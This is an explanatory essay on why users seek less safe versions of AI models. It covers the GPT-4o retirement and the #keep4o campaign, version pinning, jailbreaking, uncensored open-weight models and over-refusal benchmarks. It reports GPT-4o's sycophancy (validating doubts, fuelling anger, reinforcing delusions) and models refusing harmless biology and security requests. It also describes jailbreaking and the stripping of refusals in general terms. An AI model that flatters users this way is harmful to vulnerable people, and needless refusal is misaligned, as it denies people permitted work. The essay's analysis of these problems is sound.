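# What happens when users deliberately seek out less safe versions of an AI model

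## What counts as a less safe version and how safety changes reach users

AI developers revise their models several times a year, and some of the revisions are meant to reduce harm. In such a safety change, a developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, put a filter in front of it, or replace it with a successor that flatters people less. Many users keep using whatever the developer now offers. Others seek a less safe version by asking for the old model back, looking for ways around the new limits, or switching to a model that never had any.

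### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

The AI model behind a chatbot is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and they store what the model has learned. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and sound, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving towards people.

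A model's behaviour comes from post-training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first train the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then they have the model answer prompts, score each answer, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it is usually because post-training rewarded declining. This kind of refusal is a trained safeguard, which means it is part of the weights and is copied along with them. To change it, a developer has to produce, test and deploy a new set of weights.

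A system safeguard is separate from the model's weights. It may be a filter on incoming or outgoing messages, an age check, or a rule that sends certain conversations to a different model. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has run on. Because the parts around the model are ordinary software, the developer can add, tighten or remove them without changing the model.

A developer can change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, faster than it can change the model's weights. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company rewrote the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Those weights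 already existed, so a safeguard that has to be trained first takes longer.

System safeguards can also change what a user gets without changing the model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog (Willison (2025)) that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get one reply from GPT-4o and the next from GPT-5. GPT-4o's weights had not changed, so a user who wanted "the old GPT-4o" back at that point wanted the same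 weights with fewer safeguards around them.

### One name, several models

How much of this users can see depends on how they access the model. A consumer app offers a short menu of models or no menu at all, and the developer decides what each label refers to. A single label may cover several models. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* presented GPT-5 as a unified system in which a router chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model.

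People can also reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer chooses the model for each request and writes the accompanying instructions. Many people use an API without knowing it, because the customer-service bot or companion app they are using runs on another company's model. People can therefore still end up using an old model through such apps after its developer has removed it from the developer's own app.

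API customers need software that behaves the same from one week to the next, so developers sell fixed, dated copies, called snapshots. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the reference page for API customers, lists one from August 2024 under the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and another from that November. Choosing a snapshot so that the model stays put is version pinning. An alias is a name without that guarantee, because the developer can change the version behind it. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias, and on that page it leads to the August snapshot even though the November one is newer. Some aliases move often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the alias chat-latest on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, so a program that used the name throughout got a different model each time without anyone editing a line of its code. (OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", which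 is a good reason not to rely on companies' own labels.)

A model is deprecated when its developer announces that it will stop serving the model, and retired when the developer stops serving it. OpenAI calls retirement a shutdown. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. The model keeps working until then, so in early December 2026 a customer can still pay to use GPT-4o.

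API access to GPT-4o will not be much help to most people who miss the model, because they used it through ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) had already retired it there in February, while leaving the API unchanged. OpenAI had also sold API access to the version then running in ChatGPT, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, but that access ended too, on the dates listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| What OpenAI offered as GPT-4o | Could the version change? | Deprecation | Retirement |
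|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app | Yes | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | Yes | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in the API | No | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o after the February date, but only inside Custom GPTs (chatbots that customers configure themselves) and only until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

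The products in the table were different models. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025, each with new post-training. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, notes that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later versions. A person who pins the November 2024 snapshot today probably gets a different version of GPT-4o from the one they remember.

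### Where users look for less safety

Calling one version of a model "less safe" than another is meaningful only if the harm is specified. Newer versions are not always safer. In April 2025, the newest GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its predecessor, so OpenAI brought the predecessor back. A model that refuses more is not always safer either, since some refusals prevent no harm. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it also promised to work on "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers in the newer models.

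Users who want a less safe model can seek a version from before the safety change, the current model with its safeguards bypassed, or a different model with weaker safeguards. A different party controls access to each.

The public can use an earlier version of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, only as long as the developer chooses to run it. However, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns Claude customers that Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service, which resell the models, set their own retirement schedules, so a model can disappear from one service and remain on another. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point, but only the company can decide to do so.

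Users create a bypassed model themselves by jailbreaking the one the developer already serves, which means getting it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train each new model to withstand known jailbreaks and attackers find new ones, with no obvious end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers do, however, control users' accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly scores high, and cuts off its access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. It can also block a single end user of a customer's app if the customer attaches an identifier to each person's requests.

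Some people get a looser version with the developer's approval. The same OpenAI rules direct life scientists to a special access programme for "a less restricted version" of the service. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also offered approved security professionals two tiers of access, and the higher tier includes models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. Whether such a version is less safe depends on who uses it, so vetting users is a safeguard, but it fails if an approved user shares their access with someone else.

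A different model may come from a rival company, which decides how strict it is. Developers' safeguards differ a good deal, so a user refused by one product may only have to open another. Or it may be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer. The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to a copy on a private computer, and a user who has the weights can more easily remove the trained safeguards. An open-weight model whose trained refusals have been deliberately removed is called an uncensored model. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, it wrote in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that if attackers removed the refusals, it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a modified model, which deters casual users, but people can keep using copies they have already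 saved, and regulators then have no supplier to regulate.

### Harm to the user and harm to others

A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions, or on which a lonely person comes to depend, mainly harms the person talking to it. A model that helps someone write malware, work towards a biological weapon or make fake nude images harms people outside the conversation. These two kinds of harm can overlap, since a model that feeds a user's anger may endanger whoever the user is angry with, but a developer can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI conceded that the safety tests able to block a launch had dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company did test how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

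People who want the less safe version also differ in whether another model would satisfy them. A criminal who wants working malicious code will use any model that produces it, so a new refusal on malware probably leaves several alternatives. Someone attached to GPT-4o wants that particular model, and a rival's product is a poor replacement. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for a time in 2025 after users objected to its removal. By the company's account, the paying users who had asked for it said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation and liked its warmth and conversational style. Retiring a much-loved model therefore probably takes away most of what its users wanted.

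Criminals and devoted users also differ in what they know about the risk. Criminals seek out a version because it lacks a safeguard, while devoted users are usually not looking for danger and may be drawn to the trait that causes the harm. In OpenAI's small trial before the April 2025 launch, for example, users liked the sycophantic version. This complicates consent. Adults can reasonably claim the right to risk their own wellbeing, and OpenAI itself invokes a principle of "treating adults like adults". That claim is weaker when they do not see the risk, and it does not apply when the harm falls on someone else.

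A model's age also matters differently to attackers and to emotionally dependent users. Attackers benefit from capability, so an old model becomes less useful to them every year. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company at one point rerouted requests that looked like hacking from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, presumably because the older model had less to offer an attacker. An old model can still foster emotional dependence, since it stays just as warm and agreeable when a more capable one appears.

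Many people fall between these groups, such as a novelist with a violent plot or a security engineer testing their own network. They want fewer refusals but mean no harm. When a safety change drives them to an uncensored model, their leaving prevents no harm and puts them beyond all the developer's other safeguards.

### Does total harm fall?

Drug makers and health authorities have faced a similar problem with opioid painkillers. Reformulation means replacing a drug with a version that is harder to misuse, as the maker of OxyContin did in 2010 with a tablet that resists crushing. Diversion occurs when a restricted product passes from people allowed to have it to people who are not. Substitution means switching to another product after the preferred one is restricted or withdrawn.

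All of these have rough counterparts in AI. Retraining a model corresponds to reformulation, sharing an account with special access to diversion, and switching to an uncensored model to substitution. A developer that tests its new model against its old one measures only the effect of reformulation, and the results can be excellent even if the people most at risk no longer use either model. The policy question is whether total harm falls once users have reacted, counting those who kept the old version, bypassed the new one's safeguards or left for something else.

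## Why users ask for an earlier version back

Some users respond to a new model by campaigning for the old one. The best-documented campaign is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days by Wu's count, and only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for as long. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, many people had been talking to it for more than a year.

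### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI first brought back an earlier version of GPT-4o when it reversed the sycophantic update of April 2025, and it did so to protect users. A Change.org petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT dates from the same month, although OpenAI had not yet removed the model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The next day, Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. OpenAI had also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast, which probably made users more upset.

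Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon gave in. He told users that paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again and that the company would track their use of it before deciding how long to keep it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026; roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). The model's return within days has been the campaign's only victory.

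GPT-4o was harder to access after OpenAI restored it. Free users could not select it, GPT-5 was now the default, and from September OpenAI routed some sensitive conversations to another model. Subscribers still had reasons to think it would stay. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) reports that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, and said in a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later.

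When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, it wrote that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities, that users could set a tone such as "Friendly", and that hardly anyone still chose GPT-4o. But in August 2025 it had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among the improvements in GPT-5. The retirement was therefore probably in part a safety change. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason, however, and a subscriber who read only the announcement would have found nothing in it about risks from GPT-4o.

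### A shrinking list of demands

The announcement revived the old petition, which soon passed 20,000 signatures and had 23,930 by 11 October 2026. Some subscribers posted screenshots of their cancellations. In the press release, dated 10 February, the campaign demanded that OpenAI return GPT-4o to the app, release the model's text-only weights and issue a signed apology. It threatened a mass cancellation on the day of the retirement. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, with placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them.

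QbitAI traces how the campaign came to ask for less and less. In August 2025 users wanted GPT-4o back. In September they wanted OpenAI to stop routing them to a different model when they had picked GPT-4o. By February 2026 some were asking for the weights, so that other people could run the model if OpenAI would not. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation repeated that request for the March 2025 version. It also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model if it could not yet decide on a release. Anthropic has made such a promise about its own models. On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release of the weights alone, without the training data, methods or internal tools. As of 11 October OpenAI had not replied to any of these requests.

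Far fewer people have backed releasing the weights than restoring or keeping access through the app. The petition *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for a release under a non-commercial research licence, had only 472 signatures in October. A separate petition had 1,234 the day after the retirement, according to its organiser, Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*. Differences in publicity may explain some of the gap, but there is a similar pattern in posts on X. Wu found that 42% of posts that made a demand called for access to be restored or maintained, while fewer than 4% called for long-term preservation or a copy that users could run independently. Most supporters seem to want a service they can open on their phone, and few could run a model of that size themselves.

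Users can now reach GPT-4o only through the API, which is awkward, and OpenAI is ending that access. The company plans to shut down the oldest snapshot, from launch day in May 2024, on 23 October 2026 and the other two in January. It recommends GPT-6 Luna, a model two generations newer, as the replacement.

### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI's main evidence that few people would miss GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company gave no head count, but the campaign's press release of 10 February 2026 put ChatGPT's user base at about 800 million, which would make 0.1% about 800,000 people. The true number may be lower, because OpenAI did not define "users". If it meant daily users, and half of the 800 million use ChatGPT on a given day, the figure would be 400,000. The campaign spoke of "hundreds of thousands of paying subscribers", which fits either estimate.

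Campaigners fairly object that the 0.1% figure is a share of all users, most of whom could not have chosen GPT-4o because only paying customers had the model menu. If one user in twenty had a plan that included GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. *Save GPT-4o* adds that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 models, so they had to change back by hand. A daily count also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

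Even 2% would be a small minority, so OpenAI was probably right that most subscribers had moved on. But several hundred thousand people is still a large group, and a percentage is a poor guide to how much a retirement matters to the people it affects or how much harm a model is doing.

Before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI had already moved nearly all users off it without taking it away from those who wanted it most. In July 2025 it was the default for everyone. Six months later, with a newer default and GPT-4o available only to subscribers through a menu, about one user in a thousand chose it on a given day. But if GPT-4o harms people by making them dependent on it, much of that harm probably falls on those remaining users.

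### What users say they miss

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's removal and return. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, meaning that the writer treated GPT-4o as a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13% expressed dependence on it for work, 6% expressed both, and most expressed neither.

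People who used GPT-4o for work had spent months learning its quirks and building routines around them, and one described it as a partner in a creative business. A new model might serve them as well once they had adapted, but people who had formed a relationship with GPT-4o often had a named companion who they believed existed only in that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. For these users, opening the same app and finding GPT-5 was like meeting a stranger.

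Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a protest about rights. She used word lists to score how strongly users complained in each post about losing a choice, and to flag posts that mentioned rights, consent or having a say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts in which users explicitly complained that OpenAI had taken the choice away, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). The language of grief and friendship did not follow the same pattern. Its ratios were 1.44 and 1.12, and both intervals included 1, which would mean no difference.

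The likely mechanism is what psychologists call reactance, in which people push back when someone takes a freedom away, even if they would have given it up willingly. The evidence is thin. Almost the whole effect comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also mentioned rights. The 41 posts with milder complaints about choice mentioned rights no more often than the rest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the sample, so a few active campaigners could have produced much of the pattern. It is also possible that people who write "forced" are the sort who write about rights anyway.

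Lai describes the result as an association, but the campaign's press release presented it as proof that a user who loses a choice is twice as likely to join the resistance. Her data cannot support that claim, because she sampled only posts with the protest's hashtag and had no comparison group of users who did not join.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, sorted them according to Wu's definitions. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing a change to it. A post could contain two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

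| Reason | What the writer appealed to | Share of posts with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | Emotional support, a sense of safety, an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | Naturalness, empathy, grasp of context | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | Choice, information, fair treatment | 29.2% |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | The failure of newer models to replace GPT-4o | 28.2% |
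| Public value and social ethics | Accessibility, equality, effects on society | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and collaborative history | Help with work or study, habits and memories built up over time | 11.4% |
| Other explicit reasons | | 1.6% |

Relationships rank ahead of practical help, roughly as Lai's smaller sample would suggest. Of the people who cited personalised help or shared history, 63% also cited trust or the relationship, so using a model as a tool and valuing it as a companion overlap more than Lai's two categories imply. Someone who plans lessons or edits a novel with the same model every evening may come to value its company too.

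Only 2.32% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model or GPT-4o through the API. Wu takes this to mean that users doubted whether any replacement was possible and so spent little time discussing how to switch. Lai also found few stories of people moving elsewhere.

### What a hashtag leaves out

A simpler explanation for the silence about alternatives is that people who tried Claude or Gemini and stayed, or who grumbled for a week and then got used to GPT-5, have little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Both studies sampled people who still wanted GPT-4o, so neither can show how many former users switched, what they switched to, or whether they were better off. These facts matter most for safety policy because they determine whether retiring a model removes a risk or moves it to another product.

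The samples are also tiny. Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to less than 1% of 800,000 users, and they posted about ten times each on average. People who post about a cause are usually its keenest supporters. They also write for an audience, so they may exaggerate their grief, or argue about consumer rights because loneliness is embarrassing to admit. Wu's sorting of the posts adds some error too. On a test sample of 200 posts, a human coder and a majority of five AI models agreed moderately to well about the main reasons (0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu has not yet tested the sorting by topic or by demand, so the 2.32% is a rough figure.

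The campaign's own survey has a more severe version of the same problem. Its organisers gathered 604 responses and reported that 75% of users had more human connection thanks to GPT-4o, while 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among people who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist approved and none said their therapist disapproved. But the respondents selected themselves, at a time when good results would help to save a model they loved. People who had been harmed by GPT-4o or had stopped using it were unlikely to answer. The campaign's comparison of the benefits to those of antidepressants is also unjustified, because antidepressant trials randomly assign patients to treatment or placebo.

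The survey can identify a use that deserves proper study. Some autistic and other neurodivergent people say that GPT-4o helps them sort out their feelings and put them into words, and 79% of the survey's accessibility users said that routing had made the model harder or impossible to use. If even a fraction of these reports are accurate, a safeguard for people in distress has made life harder for some of those it was meant to protect.

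### Replika in 2023

Users had reacted similarly two years earlier to a change that was more obviously a restriction. Replika is a companion app in which people create a character and talk to it as a friend or lover. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play. In March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version, while newer users had to stay with the restricted one.

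Lai reviews the research on what happened in between. Ciriello and colleagues (2024) found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion, and that they grieved and felt betrayed by the company. Peter and colleagues likewise describe many users as distraught. Luka had removed one kind of conversation and kept the app, the character's name and the chat history, but many users still felt that someone had gone. A company can evidently cause this reaction without retiring a model, if new limits change how a familiar character responds.

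OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to anyone who paid, including people who had never used it, while Luka gave the old Replika back only to people who already had it, so its number of users could only fall. Luka's approach spares existing users the grief of losing the old version and keeps new users from forming the same attachment. Its weakness is that the people who depend most on the old version keep using it.

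Attached users do sometimes find a substitute. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, Banks (2024) found that users' responses depended on what they believed their companion was. Those who thought of it as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it. Lai places GPT-4o's defenders in the second group, which would explain why they focused on changing OpenAI's mind. It would also support the idea that retiring a much-loved model works as a safety measure. But her evidence comes from nine days of posts, and people may look for a replacement once they have given up hope.

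### Do these users want less safety?

Anyone who gets GPT-4o back also gets whatever made OpenAI worry about emotional reliance. The campaign is therefore asking for a less safe model, if GPT-4o was less safe, but few of its supporters describe it that way. The common reasons in Wu's table are warmth, continuity, fairness and the lack of a good replacement. No category is for users who want dangerous information, although complaints about refusals or lecturing could have been counted under interaction style.

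Wu found that in 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them. In 21%, they opposed routing, safety mechanisms, behavioural restrictions or similar interventions. This second group makes up one in ten of all classifiable posts. That share probably overstates hostility to safeguards, because the category also includes complaints about ordinary changes to the system. Even these users argued mostly about quality, with 39% saying that the substitute was inadequate and 30% appealing to GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers.

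The campaign's organisers ask for more than most of the posts do. In the press release they called for a "Safety Waiver" and for weights that would remain "uncensored". They believe the router misclassifies requests for help as signs of danger, and that the waiver would therefore leave users better off, but it would still remove a safeguard. Releasing the weights would go further and remove every system safeguard at once.

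In response, the July coalition argued that OpenAI could safely publish GPT-4o's weights, because in August 2024 the company had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings concern harm to other people, so they don't address the main worry about GPT-4o, which is its effect on the person talking to it. However, the coalition asked for the March 2025 version, which predates the over-agreeable April update, so its members don't seem to want the most flattering GPT-4o they can get.

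A better test would be to offer people GPT-4o's manner with newer safeguards and see whether they accept it. OpenAI says it did roughly this with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaign found GPT-5.1 colder and more "managed", and complained that GPT-5.2 expressed false sympathy when it refused requests. Perhaps OpenAI failed to reproduce the warmth. Or perhaps part of what people experienced as warmth was GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them, in which case no safer model could give them everything they miss. The posts are consistent with both explanations, and most users probably couldn't say which one applies to them.

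### Is attachment a reason to retire a model?

Some critics think the strength of the campaign is an argument against GPT-4o. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* describes a fuller argument from a critic it calls Terre, who said that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, all of which can feel like care. Terre argued that people resisted the model's retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them, and that their resistance was evidence of the problem.

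This is partly right, because if a product does harm by pleasing people, happy customers are weak evidence that it is safe. Families have sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o, and a person in the middle of such a conversation might well have signed the petition. Thousands of people could therefore write sincere testimonials even if the model was seriously harming some of them.

Protest is also weak evidence of harm, because people protest the loss of things that were good for them. Users now protest almost every retirement. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the news "painful" and the new GPT-6.2 inferior. The same month, others launched a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), against the retirement of ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. Users have even petitioned for the weights of both GPT-4o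 and GPT-5.1 to be published, although the #keep4o campaign had found GPT-5.1 so cold. The signatories may be different people, but if users campaign for models with such different personalities, much of the attachment must come from familiarity, and a campaign alone cannot show that a model is manipulative.

The campaign tells its critics that talk of "unhealthy attachment" belittles users, especially disabled ones. About 13% of the posts that made a demand in Wu's sample objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. They had some reason to feel provoked. By the campaign's account, another OpenAI employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement. Users also remember that Altman marked GPT-4o's launch with the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. It looks bad for a company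 to advertise a companion and then treat the people who wanted one as a medical problem.

However, respecting users does not oblige OpenAI to run GPT-4o forever, or anyone to accept those users' view of the risks. A doctor can take a patient's account of a drug's benefits seriously and still stop prescribing it. But the doctor would be expected to explain why, and OpenAI did not explain its decision in its January announcement.

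The critics rarely mention that if GPT-4o's users are as dependent as Terre believes, a sudden withdrawal is most dangerous for them. Lai suggests that companies plan for the end of a companion-like model, with archives, temporary, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. OpenAI gave users no warning in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in February 2026. API customers, most of whom are businesses with software to update, got three months.

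## Who wants a model that refuses less

Few of GPT-4o's defenders asked for forbidden answers, but many other people want something a chatbot has refused to give them. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 42% said it had refused a task at least once, and about 28% said they had tried to get the answer anyway. Roughly a third of the adults screened for the survey were weekly users, so about one British adult in ten had tried to get around a refusal.

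The survey's definition of jailbreaking includes simply asking again in different words. Respondents had done it to test the chatbot's limits (129), for entertainment (121) or to get specific information (120), and some gave more than one reason. One was writing a book and could not get the chatbot to describe a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread a request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". The survey had no option for criminal intent, so someone with that motive would probably have chosen "information" or lied.

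Some people jailbreak models as a hobby. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier count of 131 communities that discuss jailbreaks on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. The count is a poor guide to how many people are involved, because a community can have ten members or a hundred thousand.

### Fiction, crime and privacy

The clearest evidence of paying customers is for sexual role play. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched seven public directories of AI tools for web applications that run on uncensored models. They found 52, offering erotic role play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, or help with hacking. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month, which would put its revenue below about $280,000 a month. Its user base is small beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions, but it is only one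 service, and such counts leave out people who run a model at home.

Lin and colleagues class all sexual role play as cybercriminal activity, which groups legal fiction about adults with the child abuse material that some of these services produce. The two need separate categories, because a developer could reasonably offer the fiction to adults but should never offer the abuse material.

For crime, the available counts are of sellers and posts. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study of 212 malicious AI services, which did things like write phishing emails and code for attacks. In their own research, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where erotic role play was again among the main uses. Experienced forum members were also teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the commercial services. Subscriptions therefore probably understate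 criminal demand, and a crackdown on sellers would miss people who build their own tools.

Objections to censorship are harder to measure. Pan and Xu found that Chinese-made models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. Someone who removes those refusals may only want to read about politics. Others run a model at home to keep their conversations off a company's servers, and accept weaker safeguards as a side effect. In the British survey, 37% of people who used chatbots in their free time said they never entered sensitive information, but Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether this caution had led anyone to a less restricted model.

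### When the request was harmless

Of the 351 survey respondents who remembered a refusal, 231 had tried to get around one. Nobody checked how many of those refusals were mistaken, but a person who knows that a request is harmless has little reason to give up.

Mistakes are hard to avoid in computer security because attackers and defenders make the same requests. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". Most people who ask are honest, so even a good filter will block more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks every malicious request along with 1% of the others. It will block about ten harmless requests for each malicious one.

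Biologists have the same problem, and there is a recent measurement of it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on protein design, which can produce medicines but could also help someone improve a toxin. They wrote 47 sets of three requests. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target was a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, or a "dual-use" one, meaning a toxin or a protein from an especially dangerous organism. The models refused 20% of the harmless requests overall. The researchers also tried 15 openly harmful requests that every model should refuse. Results for seven of the models show how widely they differed:

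| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Openly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

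Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones, so a model can catch dangerous requests without turning away most honest biologists. A frustrated user of Opus 4.7 could switch to Grok or to Mistral Large 3, which refused an openly harmful request once in 75 attempts. An honest biologist would do no harm with Mistral's model, but their money would go to a product that also helps dishonest ones.

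Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had usually answered, and 21 of the 23 were harmless. Both versions refused every dual-use request. A protein designer who asked for Opus 4.6 back would therefore be asking for a model that refuses less, and on this test would give up almost no safety. (Even the dual-use requests described legitimate research, so refusing all of them may itself be too strict.)

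Nearly all the Claude refusals cited safety policy and seemed to follow a few standard forms. Weidener and colleagues think that filters outside the model may have caused them.

Over-refusal seems to be concentrated in a few fields. Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 model very rarely over-refused on everyday topics covered by its usage policy. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. Anthropic later adjusted the filters for Fable 5.1 to make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but said they would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

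*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends that caution by arguing that Anthropic would not have released such a capable model without the filters, so users who sometimes get the older model's answer are still better off than if they always got it. That is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with filters, but it leaves out users who can take the blocked question to another company.

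### Tone settings and the missing adult mode

Developers offer some lawful alternatives to jailbreaking. The simplest is the tone setting OpenAI added to ChatGPT, which ordinary users can change without any check. It may satisfy someone who finds the model cold, but it is unlikely to help a novelist who wants a gory scene that the model won't write.

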